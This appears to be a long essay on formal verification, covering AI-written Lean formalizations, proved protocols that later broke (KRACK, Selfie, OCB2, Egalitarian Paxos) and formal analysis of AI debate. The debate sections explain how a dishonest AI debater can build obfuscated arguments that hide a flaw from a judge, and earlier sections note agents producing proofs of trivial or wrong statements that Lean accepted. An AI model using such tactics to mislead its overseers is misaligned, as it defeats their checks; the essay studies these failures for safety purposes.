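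Formalizing a major proof used to take specialists years. AI agents can now write the Lean code, and a series of new cases has appeared in 2026. Several involve preprints or drafts that no referee had accepted, so they are evidence of how formalization compares with other kinds of reading, not with refereeing.

### Gaps in the proofs

The theorem MIP* = RE concerns a referee who questions two far more powerful provers, who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. According to the theorem, the provers can convince the referee of facts as hard to establish as whether a given program will ever stop. The proof relies on a test of whether the provers' answers all come from a single polynomial. A gap in an earlier analysis of such a test undermined several later results, including the original proof of MIP* = RE. Researchers replaced the test with a weaker variant.

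In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) formalized the proof that this variant works. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days under human supervision. When an agent could not prove a step and suspected that the paper was wrong, it had to file a note with the paper's claim, the obstacle, a proposed correction and the consequences for later results. People then decided whether to correct the paper, repair the Lean version or close the note.

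The agents filed 25 notes, some of which led to repairs of the Lean version and others to corrections of the paper. The printed theorem required a parameter *k* to be at least *md*, where *m* is the number of variables in the polynomial and *d* limits its degree. This was a typographical error, because a later step needs *k* to be at least 400*md*. The printed conditions also allowed *k* to be 0 in one extreme case, and several error bounds were slightly wrong (one coefficient should have been 42 instead of 40). Once the two conditions are tightened, the theorem's conclusion holds as printed.

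*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in a proof that certain infinite sums are irrational. The proof needs a run of consecutive terms in a sequence where the *n*th term is at least e^*n*. It picks a position *R*, goes back to the last earlier position *P* where the term is too small, and treats every term from *P* + 1 to *R* + 1 as large enough. But term *R* may be too small. An AI agent noticed this while formalizing the step, and another repaired the proof by weakening a lemma to allow for a small term at *R*, so the theorem still holds. A patient reader could have found the mistake without software, and the paper containing the proof had been public for only a few months.

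Counts of such gaps can mislead. In their largest run, on a different paper, Zhang, Sun and colleagues recorded 32 defective areas, but the agents had introduced 26 of them while translating the paper into Lean. The other six were places where the paper's reasoning was compressed, such as a "routine calculation" that took about 14 lemmas to write out.

One recent gap did invalidate a proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes Fukui's attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined the paper without looking for an error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden one, and suggested formalizing it. Formalization isolated a claim that the manuscript had never proved. The manuscript had argued that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but the proof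 required that their values are never square numbers. The first does not imply the second. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet at *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The theorem may still be true, but Fukui has no proof of it. The reviewer had been right to decline the paper, but the error was located only through formalization.

### Formalization compared with AI review

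AI models can also review a proof in ordinary prose, which takes much less work than formalizing it. *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) gives a rare direct comparison of the two. The conjecture is that two kinds of collections of algebraic objects, called modules, are equally numerous at every size. AI models produced most of the proofs of its special cases, and several independent AI reviews found no gap in the arguments for collections of three and four modules. On 31 July, Enomoto asked the model GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper. Gaps in both arguments emerged the next day, and the model repaired them.

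GPT-5.6 Sol had produced the results for size four and was also one of the models that reviewed the manuscript. This suggests that the task mattered more than the reader's ability. A reviewer can pass over a step that looks plausible, but someone writing a Lean proof has to supply it. The comparison somewhat favors formalization, because the model worked on it day and night for eight days. Enomoto had also only just begun to read the AI-written proofs in detail, so a human expert might have caught the gaps too.

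In another project, informal review and formalization each caught an error. Xia, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery*, studied how evenly symbols can be spaced in Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. An AI agent's first proof claimed a limit for all Latin squares but relied on properties of one special type. The team showed the proof to four AI models, and one noticed the problem. Formalization then exposed a different mistake, in which a construction used a rearrangement of the symbols where it needed the reverse one. The team fixed both errors.

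Three of the four reviewing models missed the first error, so a single AI review would probably have missed it. The same round of review also produced a confident but false claim that a certain construction would give much better spacing than it did in experiments. The final Lean proof covers the limit but not the construction, so the second error probably surfaced because someone had to write the construction down exactly, as happened with many of the flaws in NASA's requirements.

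### How often published theorems are wrong

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that formalized the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading refereed conference in theoretical computer science. It also exposed a gap in one published STOC proof. Seven papers are too few to estimate how often formalization finds such gaps.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains theorems from 50 papers in one of the most selective journals in mathematics. Its creators wrote each statement in Lean by hand and reviewed the results, then had two AI models audit every file.

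| Result of the audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it | 7 |
| The Lean version was wrong | 11 |

14% of the published theorems were false as printed, although most of the missing assumptions were trivial. That is a lower rate than the two ISO audits found, and the flaws were much milder. By October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 corrected statements in Lean, so at least four-fifths of the theorems are true once such errors are fixed.

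These figures concern theorems, not their published proofs. An AI system may prove a theorem by a different route and leave any gap in the original proof undiscovered. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which reports tests of a system on three of its developers' own papers, says that gaps in long technical proofs usually don't affect the main conclusions. That fits the cases above, where only Fukui's theorem was left without a proof.

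The last row of the table is more worrying for anyone relying on formal statements. People had written and reviewed all 50 Lean versions, and 11 were still wrong, more than the number of faulty originals. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean, has similarly had 511 corrections to 3,604 statements.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

In mathematics, a specification gap can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about repeating sequences. A sequence has period *N* if shifting it by *N* places leaves it unchanged, so the endless sequence ababab… has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on. To say that a positive number *N* is the *smallest* period, one might write two conditions:

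- shifting the sequence by *N* places leaves it unchanged;
- shifting it by any number of places smaller than *N* changes it.

The second condition has an error that is easy to miss. It includes 0, which is smaller than *N*, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so no sequence can satisfy the condition. A theorem that begins "if *N* is the smallest period" then applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, even that *N* is a million. Restricting the condition to positive numbers smaller than *N* fixes the error. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind in CombiBench, a set of problems for testing AI provers.

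Other traps come from Lean's convention of giving every expression a value, even where mathematicians would call it undefined. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. An infinite sum that grows without limit also has the value 0, so in Lean one can prove that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is at most 1. The *LeanMarathon* agents ran into this problem when an upper bound on a sum held automatically for sums that don't converge. They had to add the assumption that the sum converges, which a human reader would have taken for granted.

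Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five problem collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of contradictory assumptions. These numbers are not an error rate, because many of the versions overlap and about half of the 398 come from one collection that declared statements as axioms instead of leaving them to be proved. The checkers also cannot detect statements that are sensible but too weak. An AI system called Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than he had intended, and no one noticed the misstatement until the system found a trivial proof.

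AI agents can introduce such errors while trying to finish a proof. In the MIP* = RE project, one lemma was supposed to produce a mathematical object close to a given one, but an early Lean version accepted a trivial, unrelated object. Lean approved the proof, but the result was useless for the next step. At the end of April, the project had only one explicit placeholder for a missing proof, yet 114 of its 283 target statements were not fully formalized. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose to ten. Similarly, in Enomoto's first Lean version, two branches of the main theorem depended on assumptions that the paper did not make. Only a comparison with the manuscript revealed them.

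A false statement is easier to notice than an empty one, because the proof never goes through. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalized part of the theory of how machines learn from data, and found three false statements that had survived repeated checks by the AI agent that was working on them:

- a bound that required control over a ratio the assumptions did not limit;
- a claim that one of two things must be true, when for some values neither is;
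- an estimate of the area under a curve by a rectangle, although the curve could rise above the rectangle's top.

The agent never proved any of the three. It kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The failed proofs in Lean were a warning, but an ambiguous one, as most failed proofs are.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, had the same difficulty with a rule of logic. The rule lets one conclude that something is true of everything after proving it for an arbitrary case. The textbook adds conditions to ensure that the case is arbitrary, one of them at the end of a long definition, and an AI agent left them out. Without them, one could assume that a particular number is even and conclude that all numbers are. Lean accepted the definition, and earlier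 checks missed the omission. The agent later got stuck on a proof that used the rule and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing conditions. Over the whole project, experts spent about six person-months and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and theorems.

AI review may be most useful at this point, because it can compare a formal statement with the prose. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, many with known errors. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The newer models that audited the *Annals* statements found 11 errors that human reviewers had missed, and nobody has reported another since the dataset's release.

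### What a person still has to read

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, present Lean Compass, a tool that finds which parts of a formal project can affect the meaning of a chosen theorem. Readers can skip any lemma that appears only in the theorem's proof, because Lean has checked the proof. They still have to read the definitions in the theorem's statement and everything those definitions are built from. The tool assumes that Lean's standard libraries are correct.

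| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items a person must read |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| A theorem on Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem in quantum physics | 196 | 94 |
| A lemma on the security of digital signatures | 45 | 22 |
| Another result from the same signature project | 9 | 8 |

Carleson's theorem has a long proof but a short statement. The signature project consists largely of definitions, and on average the tool removed only 27% of its items. These figures are counts of items and don't measure the time needed to understand them, which can be long even for a single definition.

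Even when a machine-checked proof is enormous, people may need to read only the definitions. Fukui recounts that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude. The organizations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it within about a day, before anyone had written out the full argument for human readers. This was possible because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it long before. The statement needed that examination because the hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero, and Lean assigns a value at 1, where the function is undefined. If that value had been zero, an early version of the statement would have been trivially false. Mathematicians proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the number 1.

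Formalizing an alignment scheme would likewise shift human review from the argument to the definitions. Researchers have already formalized part of debate in Lean, and its reviewers could skip the proof and concentrate on what it assumes about the judge and about how much each AI can compute. They would have less to read, but these assumptions may be harder to judge than a statement in number theory. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis means, whereas no library contains an accepted definition of honesty or of willingness to be shut down. The people proposing a scheme will usually write these definitions themselves, and Fukui rightly argues that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the person who proved it also chose it. Most schemes also probably resemble the signature project more than Carleson's theorem, with many definitions and fairly short proofs.

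Reviewers can test a definition without following the proof. They can look for a realistic system that satisfies all the assumptions, a check that would have exposed the faulty definition of a smallest period. They can also look for a system that satisfies the definition of safety but nobody would call safe.

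## Designs that were proved correct and still failed

A proof covers only the design, the property and the assumptions that someone wrote down, and it can contain a mistake. Serious flaws have gone undetected for each of these reasons, some of them in designs that experts had trusted for more than a decade.

### A missing step in WPA2

In 2017 nearly every password-protected Wi-Fi network used the WPA2 protocol. It begins with a four-message handshake in which a client, such as a laptop, and an access point agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and four colleagues published a proof that this key stays secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. Cryptographers had also proved the encryption method secure, provided that it never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

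Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes how to make a client break that condition. The client "installs" the key, meaning that it starts encrypting with it, once it has received the third message. Installing the key also sets the packet number back to its starting value. The attack, known as KRACK, exploits what happens when a message gets lost:

1. The attacker relays messages between the client and the access point. The client receives message 3, installs the key and sends message 4.
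2. The attacker blocks message 4. The client believes the handshake is over and starts sending encrypted data.
3. The access point has had no answer, so it sends message 3 again, as the standard tells it to.
4. The attacker passes this on. The client installs the same key a second time, and its packet numbers start again.

WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining it with a string of bits, the keystream, which depends only on the key and the packet number. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the client encrypts packets P and Q with the same keystream K, an eavesdropper can combine the results:

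(P ⊕ K) ⊕ (Q ⊕ K) = P ⊕ Q

The keystream cancels out, so anyone who knows or can guess P can work out Q. This is a practical way to read traffic because many packets have predictable contents.

The attacker never learns the key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake, so the properties that He and colleagues proved still hold. Vanhoef says the failure occurred because their model didn't specify when a client installs the key, and because nobody had combined the handshake proof with the encryption proof. Radio interference could cause the fault without an attacker, because losing the fourth message has the same effect as blocking it. Windows and iOS 10 escaped this version of the attack only because they violated the standard by ignoring a repeated message 3.

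Shortly after the attack became public, the verification company Galois defended the earlier work. According to Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the proofs had deliberately left this behaviour out, and their models matched the standard as far as anyone knew. The second claim turned out to be too generous. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which was enough to hide KRACK:

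- it ignored the properties of the encryption that would use the key;
- it included only one of the protocol's counters, and assumed that this counter always increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard;
- it treated the handshake as a straight line of messages, without the repeats and resets that the standard allows.

The first two attempts at a repair also relied on informal arguments. Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens proposed countermeasures, and IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed IEEE's version for the key that protects broadcast messages. They let a device install a new key, then used messages from a power-saving mode to make it reinstall the old one. They concluded that the standard needed formal modelling.

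Cremers and colleagues built the model in about 12 person-months. It includes the power-saving mode and lets the adversary exploit any repeated packet number. When the model omits the countermeasures, Tamarin finds KRACK. With two of the countermeasures included, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. They could not settle whether an attacker can still make a client reinstall a broadcast key, which would let the attacker replay old broadcasts.

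### An unstated assumption in TLS 1.3

Two computers can start a TLS 1.3 connection without exchanging certificates by using a secret key they were given in advance. Each accepts any message that passes a check with that key as coming from the other, on the assumption that only the other has the key. *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) showed that a computer may accept its own message this way.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a key, and each of their machines can both open and accept connections. When Alice opens a connection to Bob, an attacker on the network sends her opening message back to her own machine, which answers it as a server. The answer passes the check because Alice's machine has the right key, so Alice concludes that she has reached Bob. If she then asks Bob whether he has a copy of a file, her own machine replies yes. If she deletes her file because of that reply, she may lose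 the only copy.

Reflection attacks of this kind were well known, so a reviewer with a checklist of classic attacks might have thought of this one. But Drucker and Gueron cited nine studies of TLS 1.3's security, and none had identified it.

In *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (nadim.computer, 2019), Nadim Kobeissi, a co-author of one of those studies, explains how his team missed the attack. The first of the team's two models treated authentication as correct if the key connected only parties entitled to use it, so a client that authenticated itself to itself passed. The second allowed each key to belong to only one client and one server, a rule that would have prevented the attack but was not in the standard. The team had accidentally repaired the protocol while modelling it, much as had happened in the BAN analysis of Needham-Schroeder.

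Kobeissi argues that the attack is weak evidence against the value of the formal work. Most applications would fail at once if they were talking to themselves, and the analysts had concentrated on much worse attacks that had broken earlier versions of TLS. Some of their proofs rule out those attacks even when a server still supports the old version. This is a fair defence of their priorities. Still, a reader needs to know a lot before relying on the word "proved", because neither the property nor the assumption that hid the attack looks odd on its own.

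The IETF eventually documented the assumption in *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS*. Housley, Hoyland and colleagues state there that the security of these keys depends on exactly one client and one server knowing each key, and on the two never switching roles. They also describe a more general attack on groups that share a key. An attacker redirects Alice's messages for Bob to Carol, and Alice finishes the handshake believing that Carol is Bob. Their advice for unavoidable sharing includes building the identities of both ends into the key, which again applies Abadi and Needham's rule about names.

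### A mistake in the proof of OCB2

OCB2 is a method for encrypting a message and protecting it against forgery. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and ISO made it a standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker could forge a message after seeing the encryption of one other message. Unlike KRACK and Selfie, this attack contradicts the security theorem.

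The forgery takes only a few lines of algebra. OCB2 uses a cipher E that scrambles one block of data with a secret key. For each message, the sender chooses a number N that is never reused and computes L = E(N), which the attacker doesn't know. The sender then XORs (⊕) multiples of L, called masks, into the cipher's inputs and some of its outputs. The forgery uses only one arithmetic fact, 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let *s* be a fixed, public block that records the size of a full block.

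To encrypt a message of two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, the sender computes a tag for detecting forgery and two encrypted blocks:

C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ *s*)

For a message of one full block, M, the encrypted block and the tag are:

C = M ⊕ E(2L ⊕ *s*)

T = E(6L ⊕ M)

The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is *s*, so that C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ *s*). He then sends the receiver a one-block message with the same N, using C₁ ⊕ *s* as the encrypted block and C₂ ⊕ M₂ as the tag. The receiver decrypts the block:

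M = C₁ ⊕ *s* ⊕ E(2L ⊕ *s*) = 2L ⊕ *s*

The correct tag for this M is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ *s*), which equals E(4L ⊕ *s*). This is C₂ ⊕ M₂, the tag the attacker sent, so the receiver accepts the forged message.

This first forgery produces a block of apparent nonsense, but within weeks Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata extended the attack to decrypt other people's messages. ISO then moved to withdraw OCB2.

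Rogaway's proof relied on an earlier result about masked ciphers, which was correct but holds only if each mask is always used in the same way, either on both the input and output of the cipher or on the input alone. OCB2 does not always meet this condition. In the attack, the sender uses the mask 2L on both the input and output, while the receiver uses it on the input alone.

People had written and checked this proof by hand. In a proof assistant, Rogaway would have had to prove that the condition for the result about masks held before applying it, and the attempt would probably have exposed the problem. OCB2 is therefore as much a failure of informal review as of proof, and it is more evidence for machine checking than against it. Proof assistants can also have faults. The public list of faults in one of them, Agda, has included 83 reports of ways to prove something false, most of them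 since closed.

### A specification with the same bug as the code

Egalitarian Paxos keeps several copies of a database in agreement without putting one machine in charge. Its designers published it in 2013 and supported it with a proof, a TLA+ specification and working code. In 2020 Pierre Sutra reported that the specification and the code contained the same error, which could make the copies diverge.

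When a machine stops responding, another can take over its unfinished work by starting a new numbered round. The second machine queries a majority of machines for what they have accepted, and must keep the value accepted in the highest round. Each machine therefore has to store both the latest round it has joined and the round in which it accepted its current value. Egalitarian Paxos stored only one of these numbers, and a simplified example with three machines shows why that is dangerous.

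| Round | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A accepts the value *x*, then the round fails |
| 2 | B and C accept *y*, and since they are a majority, *y* is final |
| 3 | A joins, but the round fails before anyone proposes a value |
| 4 | A newcomer asks A and B what they have accepted |

A should report that it accepted *x* in round 1, and B that it accepted *y* in round 2, so the newcomer would keep *y*. But A stores only one round number, which it overwrote when it joined round 3. It therefore reports *x* with the number 3, and the newcomer replaces *y*, which was already final, with *x*. In Egalitarian Paxos, the values include lists of which commands depend on which others, so two machines could run the same commands in different orders.

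Microsoft's method of checking a program's logs against its specification would not have revealed this flaw, because the program did what the specification allowed. A model checker could find it, since the final disagreement violates an obvious property, but only if the search went far enough to include several failed rounds. The flaw remained for seven years in a protocol that many researchers had studied and built on.

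### Bugs in verified software

Famous failures don't show how reliable verified systems are in general. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues looked for bugs in three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs that their code was correct. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and other software. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. One of the tool bugs could make a crashed prover look like a successful proof. Several of the 16 had serious effects, such as crashing a server or giving clients wrong results.

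The last result is encouraging for anyone interested in designs, because errors of that kind broke Chord and Egalitarian Paxos. But it comes from three research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs remained in them.

Tests of C compilers, the programs that turn C code into machine instructions, come closer to a controlled comparison. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test whether compilers translate them correctly. Over three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs. The compilers they tested included CompCert, most of which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had verified with a proof assistant.

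CompCert had bugs too, but in places the proof didn't cover. Some were in the part that first reads the program, which was unverified at the time. Another came from the formal description of a processor, which didn't limit the size of certain numbers, although the real instructions have limited room for them. After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no errors that produced wrong code in the verified middle of the compiler, although every other compiler they tested had errors there. CompCert optimizes programs less aggressively than its main rivals, so it had fewer opportunities to go wrong, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the absence of such errors.

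### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers have argued about the value of proofs for two decades. In an essay first circulated in 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that "provable security" encourages false confidence. A typical theorem establishes that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and it covers only the kinds of attack included in its definition of security. Readers who see the word "proof" may forget both limits.

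They also doubted that people read the proofs carefully. One of their examples was OAEP, a widely adopted way of preparing messages for encryption. Its designers published a proof in 1994, and seven years passed before Victor Shoup showed that the proof established less security than people had believed. Other cryptographers soon found a different proof for OAEP's most common use, so no system broke.

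Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, answered in 2006 with a scathing essay in defence of rigorous cryptography. He argued that misreading a theorem is the reader's mistake and no reason to do without theorems. Galois makes a more practical argument, using WPA2 as its example, that a proof rules out a certain kind of flaw in a particular area, so the next analyst knows to look elsewhere. Formal analysis had also found a problem in an early version of WPA2, which the standard's designers fixed.

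There is some evidence for this. *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas, 2021) reports that Drucker and Gueron discovered Selfie by identifying a gap in the proofs. A prose claim that TLS 1.3 authenticates both sides would have given them less to examine. Vanhoef, however, did not find KRACK through the 2005 proof, which did not cover key installation and so could have led him to it. He was checking a detail of OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code for another paper when he noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program called it twice.

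Koblitz and Menezes were right that a published proof can go unread, as the case of OCB2 later showed. Their criticism applies less well to machine-checked proofs. Much of the dispute is about how researchers should describe proofs, and neither side's case depends on proofs being useless or complete.

### Whether proofs make people stop looking

The most direct evidence of complacency comes from Vanhoef, who broke WPA2 with the KRACK attack. In his conference talk *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (2017), he recalled that an examiner at his doctoral defence in July 2016 had asked whether WPA2 was really secure. He answered that it seemed to be, because it had a proof and nobody had attacked it successfully in 14 years. Within about a year he had written the paper on KRACK.

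The anecdote shows that a proof can reassure an expert, but he also cited the lack of attacks, and he kept looking. Other features of WPA2 may have discouraged scrutiny more. In Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green puts much of the blame on IEEE, which wrote the standard in private meetings, made it hard for outsiders to obtain and described parts of it only in scattered fragments of pseudocode. Cremers and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed away because WPA2's counters interact in ways that are hard to analyse.

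The time it took to find each flaw doesn't settle whether proofs drive reviewers away. KRACK appeared 12 years after the proof for WPA2, and the attack on OCB2 appeared 14 years after Rogaway's proof. But TimSort went 13 years without a proof before anyone found its underlying fault, and the flaw in Needham-Schroeder went unnoticed for 11 years before the BAN analysis and only six years after it. TLS 1.3 had more formal analysis than any of them. If proofs generally drove reviewers away, it should have been among the last designs they examined, but the Selfie attack appeared within a year of its release.

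What researchers say about a proof probably matters more than whether it exists. Galois admits that researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure", because the exact theorem sounds less interesting. Readers of that announcement have no reason to ask when a WPA2 client installs its key. The question would be obvious if they were told that the proof covers the key's secrecy but not how the client uses the key.

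## Debate between AI systems

Debate probably has the most complete record of formal work of any alignment scheme. Researchers published the first theorem about it in 2018 and were still proving new ones in October 2026. People found debate's main weakness by reasoning about the scheme and playing it as a game.

### The 2018 theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AIs on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AIs each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each AI is trained only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

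To study the claim mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI gives this judge a solution to check, the judge can settle the questions in the class NP. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes finding the best move in Go when the length of the game is limited.

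Counting prime numbers shows how the debate works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six.

1. Alice splits her count into four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second number, because only 11 and 13 are prime.
2. She claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again challenges the second number.
3. She claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob challenges the second number once more.
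4. She now has to name the prime and says 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only adds small numbers and checks one number for primality. For the primes below 2^100, the same debate would need only 100 splits.

Bob has a much harder job, because at every split he has to know which half Alice miscounted. In a large range, he might have to count the primes himself. He can do this in the theorem because both debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues stated this assumption openly, as well as the assumption that the judge never makes mistakes. They called their complexity results "analogies only", and warned that if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute.

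The paper's one computer experiment could not test the first assumption. The judge, a small neural network, had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But a search program played both sides and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so neither debater was short of computing power for such a simple game.

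### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the game. An honest and a dishonest debater argued about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but not solve the problems themselves.

Dishonest debaters sometimes evaded questions, or used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. These tricks had no counterpart in the 2018 theorem, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent them. For example, an opponent could question a copy of the debater (or, with human players, a teammate) who had not seen the later argument, so that a change of meaning would make their answers inconsistent.

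They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that there is a flaw but neither can feasibly locate it. Such arguments are easy to build. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. Bob knows that the argument is broken but not where. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

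A judge who checks one step of an obfuscated argument will almost certainly find it correct. A long honest argument looks much the same to the judge, because each step seems correct while the opponent insists there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they reported no success rate. Barnes told a reader they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

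They also described the loss formally. If the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Each of these conclusions has a complete written argument short enough for a judge, who may use random numbers, to check. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

The 2018 theorem is correct, and the paper states the assumption that fails. The proof also makes the weak point easy to identify, because one step requires Bob to know which half is wrong. But the theorem did not show how often real debaters would get stuck there. Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising the general worry years earlier. They present only one finding as new, which is that dishonest people could often create such situations in ordinary language.

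### Doubly-efficient debate and its Lean proof

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate in which the honest debater needs only limited computing power, even against an unlimited opponent. One debater, Alice, writes out her entire reasoning in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by going through the steps in order, so Alice cannot hide one in an unwritten part of the argument.

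Human judges disagree, so the main theorem lets their answers be random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its method is flawed. She has to predict what share of people, say three-quarters, would agree that the method is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the method clearly flawed is close enough to her prediction.

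Small errors in these predictions can add up. A conclusion might require 1,000 steps, all of them certain to be judged correct. If Alice's prediction for each step is 0.1 percentage points too low, the predicted chance that they all pass falls from 100% to about 37%. The theorem therefore includes a Lipschitz condition, which requires that if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most K times that amount.

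The number of human judgements then depends on K and not on the length of the reasoning, but it can still be huge. With K equal to 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presumably chose their constants to simplify the proof, and a practical version might need far fewer answers.

They also formalized this theorem in Lean. The formal version differs from the paper in several ways, most of them listed in the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*:

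- **The Lipschitz condition.** The paper's condition has to hold for every input and every alternative pattern of human answers. The Lean version lets only one of these vary, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.
- **Costs.** The Lean version does not cover memory use (space complexity), and counts only requests for human judgement as taking time.
- **Randomness.** In the paper, each debater contributes a random number and the protocol combines them, so that neither can control the result. In Lean, the random numbers come from a trusted outside source.
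- **Constants.** The two versions use different numbers, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones.

The change to the randomness matters most if one debater is dishonest. The Lean proof does not check the step that should stop a debater from choosing convenient random numbers.

Neither the project's description nor *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) mentions an error in the paper. This is good evidence that the central argument is valid, but little evidence of how often formalization finds flaws in alignment schemes. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and worked on it partly to learn a new version of Lean. The team also released the formal proof and the paper together, so they could have corrected any mistake before publication. Lean could not have revealed a problem like obfuscated arguments, which arises from the assumptions of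 a correct theorem.

Lean may have been more useful for the next version of debate. In their 2025 paper, Irving and his coauthors jokingly thank Lean for rejecting his "incomplete understandings" of earlier versions of the proof. They give no details, but the remark suggests that trying to formalize the proof exposed gaps before publication.

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument, which is a serious limitation because an AI may have learned a shortcut that takes far fewer steps than any version a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the natural remedy, expanding only the disputed steps, brings back obfuscated arguments. It considers letting Bob test Alice on a similar problem that he has constructed so that he knows the answer. For example, if Alice claims to know that a huge number has no factors in certain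 ranges, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. This doesn't work in general, because for some problems nobody can feasibly create a typical example with a known answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

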